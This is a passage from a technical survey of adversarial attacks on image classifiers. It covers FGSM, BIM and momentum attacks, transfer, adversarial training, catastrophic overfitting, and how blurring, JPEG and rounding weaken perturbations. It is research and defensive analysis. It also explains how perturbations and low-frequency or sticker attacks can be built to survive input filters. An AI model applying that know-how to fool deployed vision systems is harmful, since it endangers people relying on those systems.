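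The one-step least-likely-class attack also did less damage at a budget of 16 than at 8. Every perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16, so a larger budget can't hurt an attacker who uses it well. The attack must have overshot on some images, as FGSM does in the two-pixel example.

Part of the problem is where the attacker measures the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first took a random step of half the budget, then computed one gradient and spent the other half on a sign step toward the least likely class. At a budget of about 16, this raised the error rate on Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%. They concluded that the loss is generally less smooth right next to the data than a little further away. Two gradient steps raised the error rate further, to 86.3%.

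### Which attack transfers better

FGSM at first seemed to have the advantage when a perturbation has to transfer to another network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer among four Inception networks, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16. The ranges below cover all pairs of networks.

| Attack | Error on source network | Successful images that also fool the target | Total error on target |
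|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM's total error rate on the target networks is only a few percentage points higher than BIM's. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random initialisations, the rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for BIM. The usual claim that attacks transfer worse the better they fool their own network is based on the middle column. That column includes only images that fooled the source network, and BIM fools it with more images, including harder ones. The least-likely-class attack did transfer badly, with a total error rate on the targets not far above the roughly 22% that Inception v3 gets wrong on clean images.

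Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods overfit to the source network's particular weights. The size of the perturbation may also affect transfer. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, while BIM changes many by less, so FGSM usually makes a larger L2 change at the same ε. Transfer rates rose with ε for every attack Kurakin and colleagues tested.

Dong and colleagues changed the picture by adding momentum to BIM. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

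G ← μG + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁, then x ← x + α·sign(G)

The decay factor μ controls how long old gradients count, and μ = 0 gives ordinary BIM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 size stops one steep gradient from dominating the total. A pixel's contributions build up if its slope keeps the same sign and largely cancel if the sign keeps changing. With Inception v3 as the source, FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, BIM on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. On Inception v3 itself, BIM and the momentum attack both succeeded on every image. The momentum attack won both the targeted and the untargeted attack tracks of a contest held with the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, according to the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

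BIM's 100% success rate on Inception v3 is hard to reconcile with the 74% error rate implied by Kurakin and colleagues' figures. The experiments used different images and settings, but the cause of the gap isn't clear. Dong and colleagues also found that plain BIM transferred better than FGSM between some pairs of networks. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, for example, BIM succeeded on 35.8% of images and FGSM on 32.7%.

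Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked old and new attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and, for most of the iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, and its architecture is quite different from those of the other three networks.

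| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

MEF looks for regions where neighbouring images also have a high loss. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. Both are iterative and transfer far better than FGSM. Plain BIM still did worse than FGSM on all seven other ordinary networks and all five defences in the benchmark, so the 2016 finding holds for the two original attacks but not for iterative attacks in general. BIM's weakness is that it follows the source network's gradient at a single point, and the later methods correct for this by averaging over steps, neighbours or transformed copies.

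### Training on one-step images

FGSM was also fast enough for adversarial training, which adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. These images have to be recomputed throughout training because the network keeps changing, and L-BFGS was too slow for that. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. This cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images of MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

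In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues extended this to ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial images made with the one-step least-likely-class method. They drew the budget ε at random, up to 16, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
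|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step, least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network looked almost immune to one-step attacks but was essentially no more robust to iterative ones, and it did slightly worse against BIM than before.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, its accuracy at ε = 16 was 87.0% on attacked images and only 76.6% on clean ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of plus and minus changes depends on the label. With only one step, the pattern is simple enough for the network to recognise and use to identify the label. The effect vanished with attacks that didn't use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose patterns are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues recommended using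 the network's predicted label instead of the true one. More generally, if accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, something is wrong with the attack.

Label leaking can't explain the whole failure, because the least-likely-class attack doesn't use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found that the training objective is another cause, because it doesn't distinguish between two ways of getting a low loss on one-step images. The network can be robust throughout the box, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient points the wrong way.

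They examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 and found several signs of the second:

- The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, down from 0.13 in the ordinary network.
- One-step images computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, but images computed on an ordinary Inception v4 caused 36.3%. An attacker did better without the network's gradients.
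- One-step images computed on the trained network were also weak against ordinary networks, so it had not simply learned to recognise them.
- A random step before the gradient step raised its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps managed only 58.3%, which means that the first gradient was a worse guide than chance.

This is another case of gradient masking. With defensive distillation the gradients vanished, but here they were larger on average than in the ordinary network and pointed in directions that didn't help the attack.

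Training against iterative attacks avoids this problem, because their small steps can follow the curve of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues got no benefit from it on ImageNet, but Mądry and colleagues did on smaller images. Their networks kept an accuracy of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. The method requires several extra passes through the network for every training image.

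### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training takes more computation, so researchers have kept working on one-step training, now usually called fast adversarial training. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the one-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and recorded its accuracy under ten-step PGD falling from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data.

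Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 25 to 100 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to zero. The only warning was that this similarity declined over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The earlier value of 0.82 suggests that an adversarially trained network, before it collapses, is much closer to linear within the box than an ordinary one.

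Some iterative attacks fail to reveal the problem. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget, and they start in the region where the gradients are misleading.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a counterpart to the two-pixel example in a real network. They varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The harmful images lay between the clean image and the point the training attack reached, so a full step passed over them. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training that always uses the same large step.

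Their remedy adapts the step length to the curvature, which they estimate from the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the training step. On a linear model it would be 1. For a short step of length α in direction v,

1 − similarity ≈ (α²/2)·‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv/‖g‖

H is the Hessian and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient g. The measure therefore reflects changes in the gradient's direction but not in its length. It adds almost no computation, because one-step training already computes both gradients. In one run, it started to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

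Researchers disagree about the underlying cause of the collapse. Pan moved a network's weights in a straight line from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, so nothing in the training objective moves the weights back. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the network losing features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates it to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. That account fits well with label leaking, where the FGSM pattern itself reveals the correct label. These explanations may describe the same event at different levels.

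### Where one-step attacks stand now

One-step attacks are now good enough for training if something prevents the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over 20 fast training methods using the same networks, settings and data. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Steps per training attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
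|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | one | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| LIET | one | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | one | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | several | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | several | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

LIET removes label information from the attack's starting point and training signal, while NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training, usually from before any collapse, so plain FGSM doesn't score near zero. Pan and Yao say that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training. That is clearly true of plain PGD training, but PGD training with weight averaging is the fairer comparison because the one-step methods also use averaging. On CIFAR-10, the one-step methods come within half a percentage point of that version in less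 than half the training time.

Reliability is a bigger concern than average performance. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6%. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where it slightly beat PGD with weight averaging. None of its runs collapsed, but because there were only four per dataset, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%.

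Single-step attacks have largely disappeared as a test of robustness. Pan and Yao evaluate with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and one further strong attack, and don't report accuracy under FGSM. AutoAttack combines four attacks, none of them single-step: two versions of PGD that adjust the step length automatically, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square, which uses random search and needs no gradients. Even PGD with many steps can overestimate a network's robustness. LIET's accuracy was 56.0% under 50-step PGD, six points higher than under AutoAttack.

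FGSM is still a common baseline. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of transfer between medical-imaging networks, runs it alongside six stronger attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Low accuracy under FGSM shows that a network is not robust at that budget, since every error the attack causes comes from a perturbation within the budget. If accuracy stays high, the network could be robust, or the attack could have failed only because the gradient at the clean image was misleading.

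## What smoothing does to a perturbation

In the attack results so far, the network received the attacker's images unchanged. A filter placed before the network changes both the picture and the perturbation. For the simplest filters, we can work out the two effects separately.

### Four patterns under a mean filter

A filter is linear if every output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels, as with a mean filter or a Gaussian blur. We can then write it as a matrix H with one row per output pixel. For a 3×3 mean filter, each row contains nine entries of 1/9 and zeros everywhere else. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

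H(x + r) = Hx + Hr

The classifier receives the blurred image plus the blurred perturbation, and Hr is the same whatever picture the attacker added r to.

The pattern of r determines how much of it remains after smoothing. In the four patterns below, every pixel changes by +ε or −ε, so all four have the same L∞ size and the same L2 size. The table shows the result for one pixel whose change is +ε before smoothing. The last column uses ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

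| Pattern | Changes in the 3×3 window | After the filter | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform patch | nine +ε | ε | 16 |
| Random signs | a random mix | about ε/3 in size | 5.3 |
| Checkerboard | five +ε, four −ε | ε/9 | 1.8 |
| One-pixel stripes | three +ε, six −ε | −ε/3 | −5.3 |

The figure for random signs is a root mean square. The sum of nine random signs typically has a magnitude of about 3, which the filter divides by 9. The stripes change sign because each window covers one stripe with the pixel's own sign and two with the opposite sign. A uniform patch loses strength only at its edges.

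### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. The finest wave a pixel grid can hold repeats every two pixels. The Fourier transform represents any image as a sum of waves with different frequencies, directions and heights. Away from the image's edges, a linear blur multiplies each wave by a number. For a 3×3 mean filter and a wave that runs along the rows and repeats every T pixels, that number is (1 + 2cos(2π/T))/3. A low-pass filter keeps low-frequency waves and weakens high-frequency ones.

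| Wave repeats every | 3×3 mean filter | Gaussian blur, standard deviation 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3 pixels | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 pixels | −0.33 | 0.01 |

One-pixel stripes repeat every two pixels in one direction, so the filter multiplies them by −1/3. A checkerboard varies in both directions, so the filter applies this factor twice, which gives 1/9.

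The mean filter is a crude low-pass filter. It removes waves with a period of three pixels but leaves those with a period of two pixels at a third of their amplitude, with the sign reversed. It reduces checkerboards of one-pixel and two-pixel squares equally, to an amplitude of ε/9. The Gaussian blur leaves about 8% of the checkerboard with two-pixel squares and 0.02% of the one with one-pixel squares.

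*Checkerboard* (2026) tested both patterns as triggers for a backdoor attack, at a strength of 24/255. After a 5×5 mean filter, the trigger with one-pixel squares worked 18% of the time and the one with two-pixel squares 76%. The filter reduces both patterns to 1/25 of their height, so the amount left over can't explain the gap. More training images were poisoned with the coarser trigger, which may be part of the reason.

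### Median filters, rounding and JPEG

A median filter can't be written as a matrix H, because the neighbour it selects depends on the values in the window. On a flat grey area covered by one of the four patterns, every value is ε above or ε below the grey, and the median is whichever value fills more of the window. A 3×3 median filter therefore keeps a checkerboard and inverts one-pixel stripes, both at full strength, but it removes a single changed pixel. In textured areas, the result depends on how the perturbation compares with the texture.

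Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value independently of neighbouring pixels. With eight levels per colour, the levels are about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. If the original values are evenly spread, a change of 4 pushes about one in nine over a rounding threshold and has no effect on the rest. Each value that crosses a threshold changes by about 36, so the average change is still about 4. Rounding a photograph therefore adds noise to the perturbation but removes little of its average effect. Rounding MNIST digits to two levels works much better, because most of their pixels start near pure black or white, far from the threshold.

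JPEG represents each block of pixels as a sum of 64 patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern rather than the pixel values. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, point out that this rounding is the only step that discards information, apart from colour conversion. At quality 50, the standard brightness table rounds the finest pattern to multiples of 99. A checkerboard with ε = 16 on a flat grey block contains about 105 units of that pattern, which JPEG rounds to 99, so more than half of the checkerboard's energy (its squared size) survives. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically contains only about 16 units of each pattern, and JPEG rounds most of these amounts to zero. So JPEG can preserve a regular pattern that a mean filter nearly erases.

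### When an attack survives

Take a linear classifier and let w be the wrong class's weights minus the true class's. A perturbation r then raises the wrong class's logit, relative to the true one, by w·r. Call this the effect of the attack. The unfiltered attack succeeds if its effect exceeds the image's margin, measured here in logits. With a linear filter in front, the attack survives if

w·Hr > margin of Hx

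Suppose the margin is 2, and the filter leaves it unchanged but cuts the effect of each perturbation to one third. FGSM, which uses its whole budget, has an effect of 10 before filtering and 3.3 after, so it still fools the classifier. L-BFGS, which stops just past the boundary, drops from just over 2 to 0.7 and fails. The difference comes entirely from how far each attack went past the boundary. To survive this filter, a minimum-norm attack would need an effect of just over 6, which an attacker could get by setting Carlini and Wagner's confidence κ a little above 4.

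In this condition, "one third" is a share of the perturbation's effect, which may be quite different from the share of its size. Suppose the weights all have the same magnitude but random signs. FGSM copies those signs, and a 3×3 mean filter leaves changes of typical size ε/3. But of the nine values averaged at each pixel, only the pixel's own reliably matches the sign of the weight there. The other eight match it half the time and cancel out on average, so the effect falls to one ninth, from 10 to 1.1, and FGSM fails as well. If the weights formed one-pixel stripes of alternating sign, the effect would become −3.3, and the filtered attack would make the classifier more confident of the right answer.

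The filter may also change the clean image's margin. If blurring cut the margin from 2 to 0.5, the L-BFGS attack would succeed because its remaining effect of 0.7 is larger than the margin.

Deep networks are not linear, so the condition is only a rough guide to them. It does fit the results of *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters* (Dang and Matsui, 2020), which tested Gaussian blurring on a few photographs and found that it worked only against small perturbations.

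### Two meanings of "sharp"

The argument that filters easily neutralise attacks based on sharp gradients has three premises:

1. Following the gradient produces perturbations that consist mostly of fine detail.
2. Smoothing removes fine detail but keeps what the classifier needs.
3. The part of the perturbation that remains is too weak to change the label.

The last premise is false for any attack whose effect exceeds what misclassification requires by a large enough margin. FGSM, which uses a single gradient, tends to have a larger margin than L-BFGS, and this counts against the way people usually apply the argument.

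"Sharp" in this argument should mean that the perturbation has fine spatial detail, although people also use the word for strong curvature of the loss around the image. These are different properties. A linear classifier with striped weights has no curvature in its logits, yet FGSM's perturbation against it is as fine as the pixel grid allows. A classifier that depends only on the square of the average brightness has a curved loss, but its gradient is the same at every pixel. The resulting perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, so blurring does not remove it.

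BIM adapts to the curvature of the loss, but nothing in it adapts to a filter it doesn't know about.

Weakening a perturbation can make it more harmful where the loss is strongly curved. In the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues studied, a short step did more damage than a long one, so a filter that only shrank a step from 6/255 to 2/255 would turn a failed attack into a successful one.

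### How much of a perturbation is fine detail?

Gu and Rigazio (2014) gave early support for the first premise in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They blurred L-BFGS adversarial images of handwritten digits, saw the error rate fall by about half in the best cases, and took this as a sign that adversarial noise is mostly high-frequency. This inference is weak because L-BFGS perturbations are barely strong enough to fool the classifier, so almost any weakening could undo them, whatever their frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of later work in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that some early success with blurring and JPEG compression, mostly on CIFAR-10, entrenched the belief that adversarial noise is high-frequency.

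In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured perturbations directly. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 images and took the Fourier transform of the successful perturbations. Against an ordinary network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, so the perturbations were high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the energy shifted towards low frequencies, giving the perturbations a spectrum similar to that of natural images. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) also found a nearly even spread for an ordinary network, but mainly low-frequency perturbations for a network trained on blurred images.

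An attacker who has not planned for smoothing still loses most of a perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across frequencies, because there are more high frequencies than low ones. Only a quarter of the frequencies are below half the maximum in both directions. A 3×3 mean filter leaves one ninth of the perturbation's energy, the same as for random signs.

This also helps reconcile the measurements. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power of ImageNet perturbations is low at the lowest frequencies and rises towards the high ones, with very similar profiles for FGSM and PGD. But it adds up the power over all directions at each frequency, so a perfectly even spread would also appear to rise, because there are more waves to add up at higher frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of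 Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds that adversarial and clean images differ mainly at high frequencies. It plots the ratio of the two, which exaggerates differences where the clean image has little energy.

Other results do conflict. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) concludes that attacks focus mainly on high frequencies, while *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) finds that the differences between clean and attacked images are mainly low-frequency. Maiya and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the dataset. In their measurements, CIFAR-10 networks responded most to high frequencies and ImageNet networks to low and middle ones. They analysed gradients rather than finished perturbations, which may be why their ImageNet result differs so much from that of Shao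 and colleagues. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the network's own frequency bias matters as well as the data.

Architecture is one source of that bias. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. A pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so small kernels respond to some high frequencies. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared networks with different kernel sizes, with and without sharing kernels across positions. On CIFAR-10, networks with small shared kernels had high-frequency perturbations. This tendency was much weaker in networks with kernels as wide as the image, and in networks with small kernels that weren't shared. The effect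 disappeared on MNIST, which has no useful fine detail. Perturbations for vision transformers had more low-frequency energy than those for a convolutional network of similar accuracy, but the transformers were still easy to attack.

The effect of smoothing also depends on the attack. Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. A sine wave, for example, becomes a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies than the original. Even very small ripples in the gradient become changes of size ε wherever they determine the sign. L-BFGS doesn't take signs, so its perturbations should be smoother than FGSM's against the same network.

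BIM falls somewhere in between, since its many small sign steps can partly cancel. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Corbino (2026) measured the energy of the differences between neighbouring pixels, relative to the energy of the image, for one photograph of peppers attacked with ε = 16/255. FGSM raised this ratio to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on how the differences were calculated. BIM (run as PGD without a random start) raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same ε changed it by less than 1%. BIM also changes many pixels by less than ε, so this test doesn't show whether its pattern was smoother or just smaller.

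*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, classifies 72% of the energy of BIM with momentum as high-frequency. A perturbation with random signs would score about 90% or more by the same measure, so the attack is rough but smoother than noise. The study also shifted the attacked images by half a pixel, which blurs them slightly because the software usually has to average neighbouring pixels. For an attack spread over the whole picture, this shift caused a loss of 31.2 percentage points, which fell to 0.4 when the attack was restricted to low frequencies.

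### Coarse perturbations and stickers

An unrestricted attack uses the frequencies that have the most effect within its perturbation budget, but the network may also be vulnerable at other frequencies. Yin and colleagues added single waves to images and found that ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency ones. They concluded that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would easily find errors, so a defence that only removes fine detail shouldn't be expected to stop such an attack.

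Later experiments support this. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, with PGD at ε = 8/255. The attack succeeded on 81% of 400 samples when unrestricted, 82% when confined to high frequencies and 79% when confined to low ones. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) searched a low-frequency space with 1/64 of the original dimensions and still found perturbations close to the smallest possible. Coarse perturbations may need to be somewhat larger, though, since *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) reports that high-frequency attacks succeed with smaller changes.

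Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested low-frequency perturbations against the four best defences from the 2017 NIPS contest. They ran BIM with momentum at ε = 16/255 on an adversarially trained network, keeping only the lowest 18% of the perturbation's frequency components. Each defence put some image processing, such as median smoothing or a trained denoiser, in front of that network. On average, the low-frequency attack did far better against the defences than the unrestricted one. Against the denoiser, which had won the contest, it succeeded as often as it did with no denoiser.

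On an undefended network, the coarse attack did slightly worse than the unrestricted one, so smoothness is useful mainly when something removes or resists fine detail. A drawback was that people could see the coarse perturbations at this budget. But the attacker didn't need the filter's details or gradients and only had to guess that some low-pass step might be present.

Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, studied an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. They found no significant difference between the frequency spectra of a clean sign and a stickered one. This is consistent with the uniform patch in the first table, because a mean filter changes a sticker only near its edges. The attack fooled the network on 90% of 40 signs without filtering, 87.5% after a 3×3 blur of the picture, and 67.5% after a 5×5 blur.

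Raju and Lipasti then moved the blur to the output of the network's first layer, where the stickers produced isolated spikes. A 5×5 blur there cut the attack's success to 17.5%, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 100% to 87.5%. PGD succeeded every time against all of their trained defences, including networks with blur layers, when it could alter every pixel by up to 8/255.

### How strong the filter should be

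Smoothing also removes detail that the classifier uses. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies, which look almost blank to people, and the networks still reached more than 50% accuracy. When they trained networks with a built-in low-pass filter, accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images fell further, from 90% to 82%, because fog mostly alters low frequencies and the filtered network relied on them more.

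A stronger filter lowers both quantities in the survival condition, the effect of the attack and the margin of the image. The table below uses invented numbers for two attacks, with effects of 10 and 2.1 before filtering. The last two columns show the remaining effect and the classifier's answer.

| Filter | Effect passed | Margin of filtered image | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0 | 10, wrong | 2.1, wrong |
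| Light | 30% | 1.8 | 3.0, wrong | 0.63, right |
| Medium | 10% | 1.4 | 1.0, right | 0.21, right |
| Heavy | 3% | −0.2 | 0.3, wrong | 0.06, wrong |

The heavy filter removes nearly all of the L-BFGS and FGSM perturbations, but it also makes the classifier get the image wrong even without an attack. FGSM needs a stronger filter than L-BFGS, so a narrower range of filter strengths works against it.

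Chen and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with filter strength on CIFAR-10, using PGD at ε = 8/255 and convolutional networks trained on unfiltered images. With a very strong low-pass filter, accuracy was low and almost the same for clean and attacked images. As the filter let more detail through, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of about 40%, then fell to zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. Vision transformers showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and attacked images even when only low frequencies remained, so strong blurring protected them less.

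Larger perturbations need stronger filters. Aydemir and colleagues compressed FGSM images with JPEG at four strengths. They measured strength in decibels by how closely the compressed image matched the uncompressed one, so a lower figure means stronger compression. The best setting was 28 decibels for a perturbation budget of 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, 25 for a budget of 10 and 23 for a budget of 20. A defender has to choose a setting without knowing the attacker's budget.

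A strong filter can also leave more errors on attacked images than a weaker one. Gu and Rigazio found that a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide reduced a small fully connected network's error rate on attacked digits to 43.5%. An 11-pixel blur reduced it only to 62.8% and raised the error rate on clean digits from 1.8% to 11.3%. Their convolutional network, however, made fewer errors on attacked digits with the wider blur than with the narrower one.

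*Dithering Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off for rounding. Dithering reduces the number of levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Accuracy under a strong transfer attack was 6.4% with eight levels and 27.8% with two. With two levels, accuracy on clean images was just as low, at 27.5%, so the dithering itself was causing the errors. Blurring the two-level images removed the dithering pattern and raised accuracy to 80.2% under attack and 89.3% on clean images.

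The accuracy lost to blurring also depends on what the images show. Bernhard and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. Low-pass filtering reduced accuracy much more slowly on SVHN, where most of the useful information is in the low frequencies. When they trained networks to rely on low frequencies, the SVHN network kept up to 41% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, while the CIFAR-10 network had no robustness.

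## L-BFGS and FGSM images after blurring, cropping and compression

Researchers began filtering adversarial images in 2014, a year after the L-BFGS attack appeared. Nearly all of their attacks up to 2016 did not take the filter into account. Most of the perturbations were also only about as large as needed to fool the unfiltered network. Even many FGSM perturbations were this small, because several groups tuned the step size to each image instead of using the same one for every image.

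### Blurred digits

Gu and Rigazio attacked four networks trained on MNIST. To save time, they used one penalty c per network, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the best c for each image. They chose the c that gave the smallest total perturbation while still fooling the network on more than 99% of images. A single c has to be low enough for the hardest images, so the easier ones get a larger perturbation than they need. The average distortion was 0.084 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, compared with 0.058 for Szegedy and colleagues' network with the same layer sizes. These perturbations were therefore probably a little harder to undo than minimum-norm ones.

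They then blurred the digits, which are 28 pixels wide, with Gaussian kernels 5 and 11 pixels wide. The table gives error rates.

| Network | Clean, no blur | Clean, 5 | Clean, 11 | Attacked, no blur | Attacked, 5 | Attacked, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.5% | 62.8% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.5% | 14.8% | 99.9% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
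| Autoencoder features | 2.0% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 78.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 53.8% | 43.8% |

Only the convolutional network benefited from the wider blur, and only it still classified clean digits well after that blur. For the other networks, the wider blur probably also lowered the margin on many digits they still classified correctly. This would explain why switching to the wider kernel raised the 100-unit network's error rate by 19 percentage points on attacked digits but only 9 on clean ones.

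Gu and Rigazio concluded from these results, and from tests with random noise, that the regions where a network errs must be fairly large, which they saw as bad news for defenders. They had expected the regions to be so small that almost any disturbance would move an image out of them. Random noise did no better than blurring. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and the hidden layers, the convolutional network correctly classified a little over 35% of the attacked digits. Their conclusion fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that enlarged perturbations still worked.

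### FGSM stopped at the boundary

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with FGSM. They asked whether an attack on a cheque's digit would still work after scanning, and imitated the scanner with small shifts, noise, blur and resizing. For each digit, they raised ε until LeNet, a small convolutional network, got it wrong. This turns FGSM into a kind of minimum-norm attack, in which the attacker looks for the shortest step that works in a fixed direction.

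| Treatment | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 99.0% | 28.4% |
| Slight blur | 98.7% | 58.6% |
| Shift by one pixel | 95.0% | 65.3% |
| Crop to 27×27 pixels and resize | 98.4% | 78.3% |
| Combined predictions from five crops | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Conversion to pure black and white | 98.8% | 99.2% |

After a little more training on a mixture of clean and transformed digits, the network classified 56.9% of the attacked digits correctly without any filter. This modest change to the weights undid almost as many attacks as the blur did. Because the attacked images lie so close to the decision boundary, a high recovery rate is weak evidence that a filter removes anything specific to adversarial images.

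Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial images are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their best argument is the black-and-white conversion, since rounding to two levels suits MNIST so well. But the conversion works only if the attacker makes many small changes instead of a few large ones. They acknowledge that it may not remove other kinds of perturbation, and suggest adding the speckle removal that document scanners commonly use. The conversion also has no obvious equivalent for colour photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range.

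### Where each attack changes a photograph

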